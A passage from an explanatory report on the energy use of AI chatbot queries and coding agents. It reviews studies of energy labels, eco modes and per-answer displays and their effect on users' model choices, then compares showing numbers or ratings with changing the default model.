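The energy use of the everyday activity can be as uncertain as the AI figure. Willison calculated that 0.34 Wh equals 5 seconds of Netflix if streaming takes 240 Wh an hour, or 10 seconds if it takes 120 Wh, the two ends of an estimate for 2019. At the 70 Wh an hour given in ITK Dev's *Project*, a set of notes on climate nudges, it would be 17 seconds. ITK Dev also gives about 100 Wh for boiling one cup of water, but heating a quarter of a litre from 20 to 100 °C takes only 23 Wh, so 100 Wh is closer to the energy needed for a full litre. ITK Dev does warn that such comparisons are rough.

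These comparisons also often measure different parts of each system. When Google compares a prompt to nine seconds of television, it includes the energy used by the television set but not by the studio or the broadcaster. For the prompt, it includes the data centre but not the user's screen.

Couch compared the energy used by coding agents in a day with that of running a dishwasher once. For heavy users, this is more useful than the burrito comparison because it is based on the tokens used in a whole working day, although the energy per token is still an estimate.

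### Whether displays change behaviour

There is little evidence on how showing energy use affects people who use AI, and the strongest result comes from a study of energy labels. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people in Britain to choose between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. A randomly selected group also saw energy grades like those on European appliances, F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one. Of the people who saw the grades, 39.3% chose the three-star model, compared with 4.7% of those who didn't.

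Both options secretly ran the same model, yet people who picked the B-rated one were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people perceive the answers as worse because they expect them to be. This explanation is plausible, but participants picked their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The experiment also involved a single low-stakes task and took about ten minutes, so it can't show whether people would keep choosing the B-rated model at work.

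People seem much less willing to wait. Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Slow Down*, gave 89 American computer science students a working chatbot with five "eco modes", each slower than the one before. Students preferred the mildest mode to the default about 45% of the time, and the slowest, which took about ten times as long to write each token, less than 5% of the time. Students with strong environmental values were keener on the mildest mode, but their interest also fell as the delays grew.

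The savings in that study were also unrealistically large. It estimated that the mildest mode saved 12 grams of CO2 per query, about 130 times the total emissions of Google's median prompt by the location-based method. Kim and colleagues assumed that the default service handles one request at a time on four chips. Large services already batch requests, so making their users wait would save far less.

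Patkar and colleagues gave 11 people a prototype chatbot to use in their normal work for five days. It offered three models and showed the estimated energy use of each answer. Participants chose the most efficient model for 155 of 278 prompts, but they did not shorten their prompts. They used an estimated 165 Wh in total, compared with 309 Wh if they had always chosen the most powerful model. There was no control group, so nobody knows what they would have chosen without the display.

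Graves and colleagues tested their extension on nine students for a week. The students said they had learned a lot, and several felt guilty, but their total queries rose by 19%. Four students used ChatGPT less and four used it more, including one who had a lot of writing to do. The study is too small to show whether the display had any effect.

Other experiments measured intentions instead of use:

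- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans. Reading about AI's environmental costs lowered people's stated future use of AI, but had no clear effect on their plans to buy a subscription.
- An Oregon State University study of image generation found that environmental messages alone tended not to change intentions. Making users search for an existing image and specify details first did, according to Lundeberg (2026), in *Design tweaks promote responsible AI use for environmental protection, research shows*.

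*Perceptions of AI and the Environment*, a planned trial registered in the AEA RCT Registry, would come closer to testing a display. It would recruit 1,400 Americans and tell one group how much energy different AI tasks use.

Research on household energy is much more extensive. Brodeur and colleagues cite a review of 44 studies in which labels, goals, commitments and comparisons with other households all reduced energy use, by varying amounts. They also cite a synthesis of more than 430 studies in which interventions increased environmentally friendly behaviour by 2 to 12 percentage points, with education and feedback among the least effective. The 35-point effect of Klesel and Messer's label is far above that range and would probably shrink in everyday use.

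Energy labels can also influence the choice of an appliance more easily than the choice of an AI model. Someone buying a refrigerator chooses once, pays for its electricity for years and can pick an efficient one that keeps food just as cold. Chatbot users choose repeatedly, often pay nothing extra for a model that uses more energy and can't easily tell whether one that uses less is as good.

### Whether per-query figures misdirect attention

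Even an accurate display could draw people's attention to a small part of their energy use. Twenty short answers a day use about 7 Wh, or 0.02% of the roughly 29 kWh that an American home uses daily. By Google's location-based figure, they cause about 2 grams of CO2e emissions, as much as driving an average car 16 metres. Someone who gives up chatbots for the climate barely reduces their emissions, and may feel entitled to skip a change that would reduce them more.

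Users also have little control over how much energy AI uses. Providers choose the default model, how long it reasons and which data centre it runs in. Three of the nine students in the GPTFootprint study doubted that their own use made a difference, and another thought companies should take responsibility.

Greater efficiency may not reduce total energy use either. Economists call it a rebound effect when a cheaper service leads people to use more of it. If the energy per query halves but the number of queries more than doubles, total energy use rises. In an example Willison quotes from a commenter, flat screens use much less power than the old tube screens, but restaurants and bus stops now have screens where they used to have paper.

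Much of the rebound in AI probably comes from providers, since most chatbot users don't pay per query. A provider whose costs fall can raise usage limits, add AI to more products or let its models reason for longer. Some of this growth would have happened anyway as the models improved, so it's hard to say how much is rebound. Klesel and Messer found no significant increase in prompts among people who chose the B-rated model, but their sample was too small to detect a modest increase.

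These objections are convincing for short questions but much weaker for heavy use. By Bahi's estimates, one coding-agent job uses as much energy as 440 short answers. In Patkar and colleagues' field study, three of the 11 participants accounted for 77% of the energy, and the most powerful model used 89% of it to answer a quarter of the prompts. A developer who learns that a routine job takes 150 Wh can try a smaller model and save energy every day.

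A university that gets energy figures from bidders can choose a more efficient service for all its students. Published ratings could also put pressure on providers even if few users look at them, because no company wants the worst grade in its class. Open models differ enough for such competition, with a 62-fold difference in energy use within a single class on the AI Energy Score leaderboard. Rating closed models the same way would first require comparable figures.

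### A number, a rating or a different default

Suppose a large model uses 1 Wh per answer and a small one uses 0.12 Wh. Patkar and colleagues assumed this ratio for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The first two shares below come from Klesel and Messer's experiment, and the third is invented.

| What users see | Share using the small model | Average energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No energy information | 4.7% | 0.96 Wh |
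| Energy grades | 39.3% | 0.65 Wh |
| Small model as the default | 80% | 0.30 Wh |

None of the chatbot experiments tested a changed default, so the 80% is a guess. But Klesel and Messer describe defaults as among the most effective nudges. They also suggest automatically sending each request to the smallest model that can handle it and letting users override the choice.

The saving shrinks if the small model's answers are worse. If users had to repeat a quarter of its questions on the large model, the average under the new default would rise from 0.30 to 0.50 Wh, still about half the average under the old default. In this example, trying the small model first saves energy as long as users repeat fewer than 88% of their questions on the large one. A greater danger is that users won't notice wrong answers, so providers should show which model replied and make it easy to switch.

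A rating is easier to understand than a number and can influence people when they choose a model. But it doesn't show how much energy a job will take. An A-rated model given a very long document can use far more energy than an F-rated one given a short question. A rating may also make people think less of the efficient model, as happened in Klesel and Messer's experiment.

Numbers are harder to interpret. Some students in Kim and colleagues' study did not know what the abbreviations on the screen meant, and one participant in Patkar and colleagues' study wanted something that "speaks a bit more to the heart". Numbers are most useful for large jobs, where the user decides how much work to request.

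For ordinary chat, then, providers should change the default before they add a display. For coding agents, an estimate before the job starts would help more but is difficult to make. Patkar and colleagues' prototype predicted each answer's energy use by assuming the answer would be as long as the question, and its predictions were consistently too low. An agent's energy use is even harder to predict because nobody knows in advance how many calls it will make. An accurate forecast would be unnecessary if the agent showed a running total with a range and stopped at a set limit to ask whether to continue.
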